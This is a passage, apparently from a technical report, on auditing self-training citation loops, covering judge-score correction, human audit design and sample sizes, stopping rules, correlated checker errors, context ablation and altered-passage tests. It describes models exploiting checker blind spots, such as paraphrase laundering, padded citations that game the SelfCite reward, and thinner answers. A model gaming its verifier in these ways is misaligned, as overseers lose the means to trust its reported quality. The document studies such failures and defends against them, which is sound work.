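An estimate of 107% is impossible, so it would at least alert the developer to a problem. The 98% estimate after round 1 is more dangerous because it looks like a success but is almost 19 points too high. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 100%, which could also hide this warning sign in the later rounds.

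The correction fails because the unchanged checker accepts 31% of unsupported citations at the start but 95% after round 3, as the errors it can detect disappear. Lee and colleagues show that their method still works if the share of correct answers changes, provided that the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers do not change, a condition that repeated filtering breaks.

Calibrating again in every round gives limited help because the denominator, $a_s - a_u$, can shrink. This difference, known as Youden's J, measures the checker's quality. In the worked example, it falls from 0.49 to 0.05 after the first round and is negative after the second. At 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate changes the estimate of support by about 18 points.

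Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The uncorrected estimate put Gemma about 13 points behind, and correcting it with one shared calibration for both models widened the gap to 33 points. A judge's J could also differ between the versions of a model before and after a round of training.

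Separate calibrations removed the false certainty, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method did better. It starts with the share of correct answers in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{audit}})$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{audit}}$ is the share that people judged correct, $p_{\text{all}}$ and $p_{\text{audit}}$ are the judge's pass rates on all answers and on the labelled sample, and $\lambda$ sets the judge's weight. If the judge is uninformative, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In the biology comparison, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead of 4.8.

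Using a judge does not always make the estimate more precise. On a benchmark of chatbot comparisons, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges, after correction, would have given a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

A checker's scores cannot be corrected when it reports no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which a judge of deployed transaction agents flagged nothing, and concludes that only independent human data can then bound the true error rate. The same problem applies to START's accepted answers, because TRUE has passed every statement in them.

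### Designing an audit for each round

An audit has to estimate how many accepted statements lack full support, since these enter the training data. It should also estimate how many rejected statements have full support, because they show which good citations the loop is losing. A developer could run one as follows:

1. After each round, have the current model answer new questions from real retrieved documents, and run the checker on the answers.
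2. Draw a random sample of accepted statements and a smaller one of rejected statements.
3. Mix them with statements from earlier rounds, and hide both the round and the checker's verdict.
4. Have two annotators independently label each statement as having full, partial or no support, after reading all its cited passages together.
5. Measure how often the annotators agree, and have a third person settle the remaining disagreements.

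Auditing real documents matters because START's pass rate on its synthetic documents stopped tracking its citation quality on real ones. Relabelling some statements from earlier rounds also helps the developer distinguish a change in the annotators from a change in the model. If annotators have become stricter, their labels for the old statements will change too.

Annotators who see a verdict tend to go along with it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* compared human labels with GPT-4o's for thousands of cited sentences. The labels matched in 56% of cases when annotators worked from scratch and in 72% when they could see GPT-4o's label. The two groups covered different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, an audit that shows annotators the checker's verdict risks missing the same errors the checker misses.

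The TREC annotators judged only the first passage cited for each sentence, to save money. In a citation loop, this would make many sentences that correctly combine two passages look only partly supported. The audit's annotators should also record whether a statement needs more than one passage, because otherwise the audit could miss that the model has stopped combining passages. They should note which detail, if any, lacks support, to show whether the errors have something in common, such as an added duration.

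The results for accepted and rejected statements have to be weighted by how common each group is:

$$\theta = p\,\theta_{\text{accepted}} + (1-p)\,\theta_{\text{rejected}}$$

In the worked example, after round 3, 75% of the accepted citations have full support, compared with 93% of the rejected ones, for a weighted average of 78%. An audit of accepted citations alone could not show that the rejected ones are better supported.

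Agreement between annotators needs a correction for chance, because two people who label most statements as supported will often agree by accident. *Cohen's kappa* provides one:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure of agreement to compare automatic labels with human ones.

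Human labels can be unreliable too. When another person reassessed 537 of the TREC 2024 statements, their agreement (kappa) was 0.07 with the original human annotators and 0.27 with GPT-4o. The reassessment was part of a study of disagreements, so agreement on ordinary statements may be higher. The organisers' prompt suggested that GPT-4o ask whether it is accurate to say "according to the citation", followed by the statement, much like the test Rashkin and colleagues use. Human annotators in an audit could use the same test. If kappa is low in a pilot audit, the developer should clarify the instructions and train the annotators before relying on their labels.

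### How many statements to label

Suppose 5% of accepted statements lack full support in one round, and the developer wants to notice if this rises to 10% in a later one. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of statements needed in each round is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90\,]}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

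Other assumptions lead to quite different numbers:

| Change in the share without full support | Statements per round |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 5% to 10%, with five statements from each answer and a correlation of 0.2 | 780 |
| 5% to 10%, with annotators who miss 20% of unsupported statements and wrongly flag 5% of supported ones | 1,060 |
| 19.5% to 24.9% (worked example, after round 1 to after round 3) | 940 |
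| 19.5% to 21.9% (worked example, after round 1 to after round 2) | 4,700 |

Statements from the same answer tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number from separate answers. If $m$ is the number of statements labelled per answer and $\rho$ is their correlation, the number of statements required grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, which is 1.8 in the second row. Labelling one statement per answer avoids this increase, and the extra answers are easy to generate.

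If annotators label several statements per answer, the confidence interval has to account for that grouping. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a suitable method for a different task, judging whether reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar comments. It drew 10,000 random samples of whole papers, with replacement, and recalculated the result for each sample. An audit could do the same with whole answers.

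Annotation errors are a problem because they make the two rounds look more alike. In the third row, the measured shares would be 8.75% and 12.5%, so the apparent rise would be 3.75 points instead of five.

The last two rows show that human audits can miss a slow decline from one round to the next. Comparing each round with a fixed early round makes the decline easier to detect, because the changes add up.

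START's human evaluation covered 30 answers from the final model, and about 24% of the statements lacked full support. At four statements per answer, an audit of this size would cover 120 statements. Even if those statements were independent, it could reliably detect a rise from 24% only if the share reached about 41%.

Yue and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 per judgement. At that rate, labelling each of 430 statements twice would cost about $860 a round, plus the cost of labelling rejected statements. Questions that require experts would cost more.

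### Audits compared with several checkers

Audits can also supply training data. In the simulation from *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, the experimenters audited a random 40% of the answers in each round and added the true labels to the training set. This lowered the delivered error from 0.25 to 0.22. Using four checkers with independent blind regions, and rejecting an answer if any of them rejected it, lowered the error to 0.14. The four checkers cut the blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40 but required four checks per answer.

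The study attributes the weak effect of audits to effort wasted on answers the checker could already judge. This is hard to reconcile with a blind region that covers 70% of the inputs. More likely, audits improved the student, but the faulty checker still controlled which answers reached the user. Even a student trained on every answer was wrong about 25% of the time. If the checker still accepted three quarters of those errors, the delivered error would be about 19%, so audits could not have helped much more.

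The result for several checkers is probably too optimistic for citations. Real checkers often learn from the same datasets, so they miss some of the same errors. Rejecting an answer also did no lasting harm in the simulation, because a teacher replaced it with the right one. In a citation loop without a teacher, four checkers that each independently reject 20% of supported statements would together reject 59% of them.

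Using several checkers can reduce the number of false accepts, but their combined score still can't reveal the errors that all of them miss. A human audit can reveal those errors, and measuring errors takes far fewer labels than correcting them. START uses 5,000 questions, so at four statements per answer, auditing 40% of the statements in one answer to each question would require 8,000 labelled statements a round.

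A developer could therefore use several checkers in the gate and a small human audit to measure the result. If some audited statements go into the training data, the developer should keep others out, because only those remain an independent check.

### When to stop

A developer should decide when to stop before the first round, while there is no promising score to defend. One possible rule compares each round with the earlier round that had the lowest share of accepted statements without full support. The loop stops, and the developer returns to that earlier model, if any of the following happens:

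- The share is significantly higher than in the earlier round, or above a limit set in advance.
- The checker's score has risen for two rounds in a row, but the audits have found no improvement in overall support.
- The answers have become clearly less complete, as judged by people who compare them with a list of points that a good answer should cover.

The limit matters because a gradual decline may never produce a statistically significant difference. The second condition applies when retraining no longer teaches the model anything useful, even if it hasn't yet done measurable harm. The third is needed because a model can keep its citations sound by putting less information in its answers.

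Repeated testing increases the risk of a false alarm. In a loop with five audits, testing each one at the 1% level keeps the overall risk to about 5%, and detecting a rise from 5% to 10% then takes about 640 statements a round. Comparing with the best earlier round adds some risk, because that round may have looked good by luck. However, stopping early because of a false alarm would usually sacrifice little, since most of the gains in START and similar loops came in the first rounds.

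The same luck can make the chosen model look better than it is. Before using the model, the developer should audit it once more on new questions and report that result instead of the one used to select it. Between audits, the developer can run automatic tests, which take less work and can detect a decline if they don't share the checker's errors.

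## Automatic checks that do not share the checker's errors

An automatic test is an independent check only if it plays no part in selecting the training data and its errors are not correlated with the checker's. The first condition is easy to meet, but the second is harder because a different model can still make the same mistakes. For example, TRUE was trained on six datasets, and another entailment model trained on the same sentence pairs may accept the same kinds of unsupported statement.

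### Measuring shared errors

Running two checkers on the same human-labelled statements shows how much their errors overlap. Suppose a test set contains 200 unsupported statements, of which the checker accepts 36 (18%) and a second model accepts 40 (20%). If their errors were independent, both would accept about 7 of the same statements. If they both accept 24 of the same statements, the second model misses two thirds of the checker's false accepts, even though it rejects 80% of unsupported statements overall.

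*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) measures this overlap separately for each true label, as the joint rate minus the product of the two individual rates. Dividing by the standard deviations turns it into a correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{12} - a_1a_2}{\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)\,a_2(1-a_2)}}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of unsupported statements that each model accepts, and $a_{12}$ is the share that both accept. In the example, the correlation is 0.55.

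Including supported statements when measuring the correlation between two checkers' errors could hide the false accepts they share. A strict checker's errors are mostly false rejects and a lenient one's are mostly false accepts, so they tend to err on different statements. The overall correlation could then be close to zero even if the lenient checker also accepted every unsupported statement that the strict one accepted.

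Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured error correlations among language models used as judges. On VitaminC, a collection of claims paired with evidence, the average correlation between ten judges was about 0.35. They convert this into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

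For these ten judges, the result is 2.4. Adding more judges at the same average correlation could not raise it above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.9.

Most of their tests used a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. Using a different kind of model may not solve the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models' errors were correlated with those of language models.

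Frontier models and small open models shared few errors in Hossain and colleagues' tests, with a correlation of 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A second check needs to be accurate as well as uncorrelated with the checker, because even a coin toss would be uncorrelated.

The overlap can change during training as the model stops making the errors that the checker detects. A developer should therefore measure it on the current model's answers, using the labels from the human audits. If 5% of accepted statements are unsupported, an audit of 430 would find only about 21 unsupported ones, so a precise estimate would require more labels.

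### Removing the cited passage

SelfCite, the method from Chuang and colleagues, scores citations without an entailment model. It uses *context ablation*, which means removing part of a model's input text and measuring how the output changes. If a statement depends on the cited text, removing that text should make the model less likely to generate the statement. If the cited text is sufficient, the model should still be likely to generate the statement from that text alone.

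Let $C$ be all the text available to the model, $E$ the cited sentences and $r$ the statement. Chuang and colleagues define two scores:

$$\text{Prob-Drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{Prob-Hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

Here $C \setminus E$ is the text without the cited sentences. The reward is the sum of the two scores, in which the term for the full text cancels:

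$$\text{Reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The next table uses invented log probabilities for statements that cite passage B, which says that George Harrison recorded *Wonderwall Music* in London and Bombay.

| Statement | All passages | Without B | Only B | Prob-Drop | Prob-Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He recorded it in London and Bombay (the model reads this in B) | −10 | −25 | −11 | 15 | −1 | 14 |
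| He recorded it in London and Bombay (the model also remembers this) | −10 | −12 | −10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| He recorded most of it in Bombay | −12 | −25 | −13 | 13 | −1 | 12 |

The reward measures how much the model relies on a passage, not whether the passage supports the statement. In the second row, passage B fully supports the statement, but the reward is low because the model could have written the statement from memory. In the third row, the reward is high although nothing in the passage supports "most". A statement's log probability is the sum of its words' log probabilities, and the passage makes "Bombay" so much more likely that one unsupported word hardly affects the reward.

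Prob-Drop can also be low when two passages state the same fact, because the model can use the other one.

Chuang and colleagues chose this approach because they want citations to show which sources the model used. A reader who wants to verify a statement needs a source that supports it, whether or not the model used that source.

They tested the reward on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to cite individual sentences in long documents. For each statement, the model proposed ten lists of citations, and they used the reward to pick one, leaving the statement unchanged. GPT-4o then graded the results on five datasets.

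| Method | Average citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 |
| Choosing among ten citation lists | 77.5 |
| Preference training on the chosen lists | 77.9 |
| Preference training, then choosing among ten lists | 79.1 |

Both parts of the reward contributed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, F1 rose from 64.1 to 66.6 with Prob-Drop alone, 67.0 with Prob-Hold alone, and 68.8 with both.

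Preference training barely changed answer correctness (69.8 compared with 69.6). The better and worse answers in each training pair contained the same statements and differed only in their citations, so the training put little pressure on the model to change the content and did not directly reward paraphrase laundering.

### What changes when ablation becomes a training signal

Citing more text tends to raise both of the reward's scores, because it removes more evidence in one test and leaves more in the other. The chosen lists were therefore slightly longer than the originals, and training on them increased the model's average citation from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens. Its F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below the original model's 64.1.

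Chuang and colleagues corrected this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the rejected answers, and F1 rose to 71.5. But with 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 dropped back to 64.4. The decline was visible in GPT-4o's grades because GPT-4o had not selected the training data.

To use ablation as an independent check, a developer would have to keep it out of training. Retraining changes a model's probabilities for many reasons, so the developer could also calculate them with one frozen model in every round. The scores would then be comparable across rounds, but they would no longer show which passages the retrained model relied on.

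Ablation might also help find partial support if the developer calculated Prob-Drop for each word. If removing passage B makes "Bombay" much less likely but has no effect on "most", the model probably didn't get "most" from the passage. Common words such as "the" would give the same result, so a person would still need to read the flagged sentences. Both uses are proposals that the SelfCite experiments did not test.

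### Tests on altered passages

A developer can also change a passage in a known way and see whether the checker's verdict changes as it should. The edit determines the correct verdict, so the test doesn't need another model's opinion. Take this statement, which passage B fully supports:

> *Wonderwall Music* is a film soundtrack that George Harrison recorded in London and Bombay [B].

Each row below replaces passage B with an altered version.

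| Change | Altered passage | Expected verdict | Error it tests for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-topic swap | George Harrison worked with musicians from London and Bombay on *Wonderwall Music*. Critics compared it to a film soundtrack. | No support | Topical overlap |
| Changed detail | *Wonderwall Music* is the soundtrack to the film *Wonderwall*. George Harrison recorded it in London and Madras. | No support | Accepting close wording, which makes paraphrase laundering possible |
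| Deleted sentence | George Harrison recorded *Wonderwall Music* in London and Bombay. | Partial support | Missing partial support |
| Rewording | *Wonderwall Music* contains George Harrison's music for the film *Wonderwall*. He held the recording sessions in Bombay and London. | Full support | Rejecting sound paraphrase |

These cases roughly match the four categories in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024): irrelevant, contradictory, partially supportive and supportive evidence. A checker with only two outputs should accept the reworded passage and reject the other three. The developer should report results for each type of change separately, because a checker that rejects everything would get three of the four right.

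Rewording the cited passages, rather than the model's sentences as suggested earlier, can also help to look for laundering during training. In each round, the developer could reword the passages cited by a sample of accepted statements and run the checker again. People would still have to read the statements that fail this second check.

Researchers have used similar edits to test language models as judges:

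- *Time to REFLECT* (2026) swaps two citation markers in a research answer, so that a claim points to a source cited elsewhere in the same answer. This is close to a same-topic swap.
- *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* applied 19 types of edit to about 60% of the claims in its benchmark. They include near misses, partial truths, exaggerations and reversed causes.
- *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) creates a series of answers with more and more factual errors, so a reliable judge's score should fall along the series.
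- *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) gives a verifier harmless rewordings and corrupted versions of an explanation, to separate sensitivity to wording from sensitivity to errors.

The edits need to resemble the errors that models make. *ScienceJudge* (2026) observes that unsupported scientific sentences often keep most of a sound claim and change one relation between the claim and its evidence. Its developers had GPT-5.5 group labelled errors into patterns, then used those patterns to create new examples. Random edits may be much less useful. When Chuang and colleagues trained a model to prefer its original citations over randomly shifted ones, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to about 42. They attribute the drop to the shifted citations being unlike the model's natural mistakes. This was a training experiment, but a test built from unrealistic errors could be misleading for the same reason.

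Altered passages can test the generator as well as the checker. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) describes such a test for models that answer questions about scientific papers. If the edit only rewords the key evidence or inserts paragraphs from another paper on the topic, the answer should stay the same. If the edit removes all the evidence, the model should say that the document is insufficient. If the edit changes the key detail everywhere in the document, the answer should change to match. A model that still gives the original answer is not taking it from the document.

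This test would be valuable for START, whose synthetic documents usually agree with what the model remembers. A developer could supply the passage about London and Madras, ask where George Harrison recorded the album, and search the answer for "Madras" and "Bombay". A word search can't make an entailment model's mistakes, but it also can't detect an unsupported addition such as "over three months", so the test would detect only reliance on memory.

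### Recovering a masked citation

If a citation is in the right place, someone who sees the text without it should be able to work out where it belongs. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) based a test on this idea in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*. They had language models explain fact-checking verdicts, citing numbered evidence passages. For each test, they picked one passage, removed its citation markers from the explanation and asked people to select every sentence that should cite it.

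The score compares the selected sentences with those that originally cited the passage. If two sentences cited it and an annotator selects those two and one more, precision is 2 out of 3, recall is 2 out of 2 and F1 is 0.8.

Xing and colleagues tested explanations of 100 claims, with five annotators per claim. GPT-4 scored highest, with an average F1 of 0.74 when it used evidence it had selected itself. Llama 2's explanations scored 0.49. Scores varied widely between explanations, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for GPT-4's best result. Xing and colleagues also automated the annotators' task, and language models agreed with people more closely than entailment models did.

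But recovering a citation is easier than judging whether the passage supports the sentence. Anyone looking for the sentence that should cite passage B would probably pick "George Harrison recorded most of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay", because no other passage mentions Bombay. The citation would count as correct even though "most" is unsupported. The test therefore detects misplaced citations, but like the checker, it probably misses cases where the passage is merely on the same topic or supports only part of the sentence. A low score is also ambiguous, because several sentences may reasonably cite the same passage.

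### Correct answers and authors' own citations

Checks that do not judge entailment are less likely to share an entailment model's errors. The simplest is answer correctness, which START measures on ASQA by searching for known short answers. A fall in correctness can show that a model has started to leave out content, but correctness is a weak measure of citation quality. A model can give a correct answer and cite the wrong passage, or give a wrong answer because it faithfully repeats an error in its source.

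Goo and colleagues compared AttrScore-3B's verdicts with the correct conclusions for 843 examples from PubMedQA, which asks whether medical studies reach a positive or negative conclusion. They found almost no agreement beyond chance (a kappa of 0.02). They had expected this, because the checker judges whether a passage supports a claim, not which conclusion is correct.

Published papers provide another outside signal, since their authors have already chosen what to cite. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes single citations from computer science papers and trains a model to find the missing source. The model searches Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, and must choose a paper within five actions. Its reward is computed without a checker: 1 if it chooses the paper that was originally cited and 0 otherwise.

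Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 350 passages from 2024 and tested it on 299 from 2025. Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. The much larger Gemma 4 31B reached 72.0% without this training. They also distinguish between failing to find the right paper and finding it but choosing another, so a developer could tell whether the search or the choice had got worse.

The authors' choice of citation is only a proxy for support. Researchers may cite a paper to credit an idea or provide background, and another paper may support the sentence equally well. The reward also applies to a whole paper, so it doesn't show whether any particular passage supports the claim.

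Choi and colleagues' selection of examples may also favour topical overlap, because they kept a citation only if a search using words from the surrounding passage could find the cited paper. Taking the top result for the passage's first eight content words found the cited paper 35% of the time.

ATTRICITE used these citations as a reward, so they are not an independent check on that model. A developer of another citation loop could keep a fixed set of masked citations out of training and test each round's model on them. This would detect a decline in the model's ability to find sources, but it would not measure whether the model's statements had support.

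### Retraining the checker between rounds

A developer who finds a blind spot can train the checker to recognise it, using examples from the human audits. But retraining can cause new errors. After Malaviya and colleagues fine-tuned TRUE on expert labels, it rejected far fewer supported statements but accepted more unsupported ones.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, tested a way to train a checker on mathematics and science problems. A generator revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds using a checker's feedback. When the checker was untrained, its scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stagnated. They then gave a copy of the checker the reference solution, which made mistakes easier to find, and trained the original checker to produce the same feedback without seeing that solution.

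On hard mathematics problems, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained checker and 20.6% with the untrained one. When the two checkers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained checker's acceptances were correct about three to five times as often. Training the checker only to give the right verdict helped much less. For citations, developers could similarly show a copy of the checker a human note such as "the passage doesn't say how much he recorded in Bombay", and train the checker to find the gap without the note.

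This is only a proposal for citations, and the mathematics experiments differ from a citation loop, which would use the retrained checker's own verdicts to select data. The revision rounds didn't retrain the generator. When Wu and Raghunathan did train it with the checker's feedback, the reward came from the known answers, so the checker could not reward a wrong solution.

Retraining also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Suppose the developer retrains the checker after round 2 and runs both versions on the saved answers from both rounds. The pass rates in this table are invented.

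| | Old checker | New checker |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2 answers | 82% | 72% |
| Round 3 answers | 83% | 70% |

The new checker's score falls from 72% in round 2 to 70% in round 3, while the old checker's score rises from 82% to 83%. If the new checker detects an error that the old one misses, this pattern could mean that the error is spreading. Comparing the old checker's round 2 score with the new checker's round 3 score would exaggerate the fall, because 10 of the 12 points between them come from the change of checker.

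To find out whether the new checker is more accurate or only stricter, the developer needs a fixed test set of human-labelled pairs of statements and passages. Neither the checker nor the generator may train on it. Because the set is fixed, any change in the results comes from the checker. The set becomes less representative as the generator's errors change, so the developer can keep it for comparison and add a separate set of recent statements from each audit.

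The score that a citation needs to pass should change with the checker too. Goo and colleagues set this threshold with *conformal calibration*. They take the checker's scores for $n$ human-labelled unsupported citations, sort them from lowest to highest, and use the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of unsupported citations that the developer is willing to miss and the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 unsupported citations and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 181st lowest score. The checker flags every citation at or below it. If new unsupported citations come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, each has at least a 90% chance of being caught.

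In one test, a threshold set with 25 labelled citations caught 92% of errors, against a target of 90%. If a model is repeatedly retrained on its own cited answers, the developer would have to recalculate the threshold with new labels each round, because training changes which errors remain.

### Choosing among the checks

In the loops described earlier, researchers tracked second checkers' results and answer correctness from round to round. The other checks in the table have been tested only in other settings or are still proposals.

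| Check | What it can detect | Tested on citation models? | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second checker | False accepts that only the first checker makes | Yes, including over several rounds | One more check per statement, plus human labels to measure shared errors | Misses blind spots that both checkers have |
| Context ablation | Citations to text that the model didn't use | Yes, as a reward in SelfCite; use with a frozen model is a proposal | Two probability calculations per citation | Can miss small unsupported details |
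| Same-topic swap | Topical overlap | Partly: researchers swapped citation markers to test judges | Writing the passages and checking a sample by hand | Prepared examples may not resemble the model's errors |
| Changed detail | Acceptance of close but wrong wording | Partly: researchers edited claims to test judges | Same as above | Simple edits may be easier to detect than real errors |
| Deleted sentence | Partial support | Proposal; a related test exists for question answering | Same as above | Another sentence may still contain the deleted fact |
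| Rewording | False rejects and sensitivity to wording | Proposal; a related test exists for verifiers of explanations | Same as above | The rewording may change the meaning |
| Masked-citation recovery | Misplaced citations | Yes, on fact-checking explanations | Several human annotators, or a language model | A shared topic may be enough to recover a citation |
| Answer correctness | Missing or wrong content | Yes, including over several rounds | Questions with known answers | Doesn't measure support |
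| Authors' own citations | Worse ability to find sources | Yes, as a reward in ATTRICITE; use as an independent check is a proposal | Several searches per citation | The cited paper may not support the sentence |
| Retrained checker with a fixed test set | Blind spots that audits have found | Proposal; a related method exists for mathematics and science | New human labels in each round | May create new blind spots, and the test set ages |
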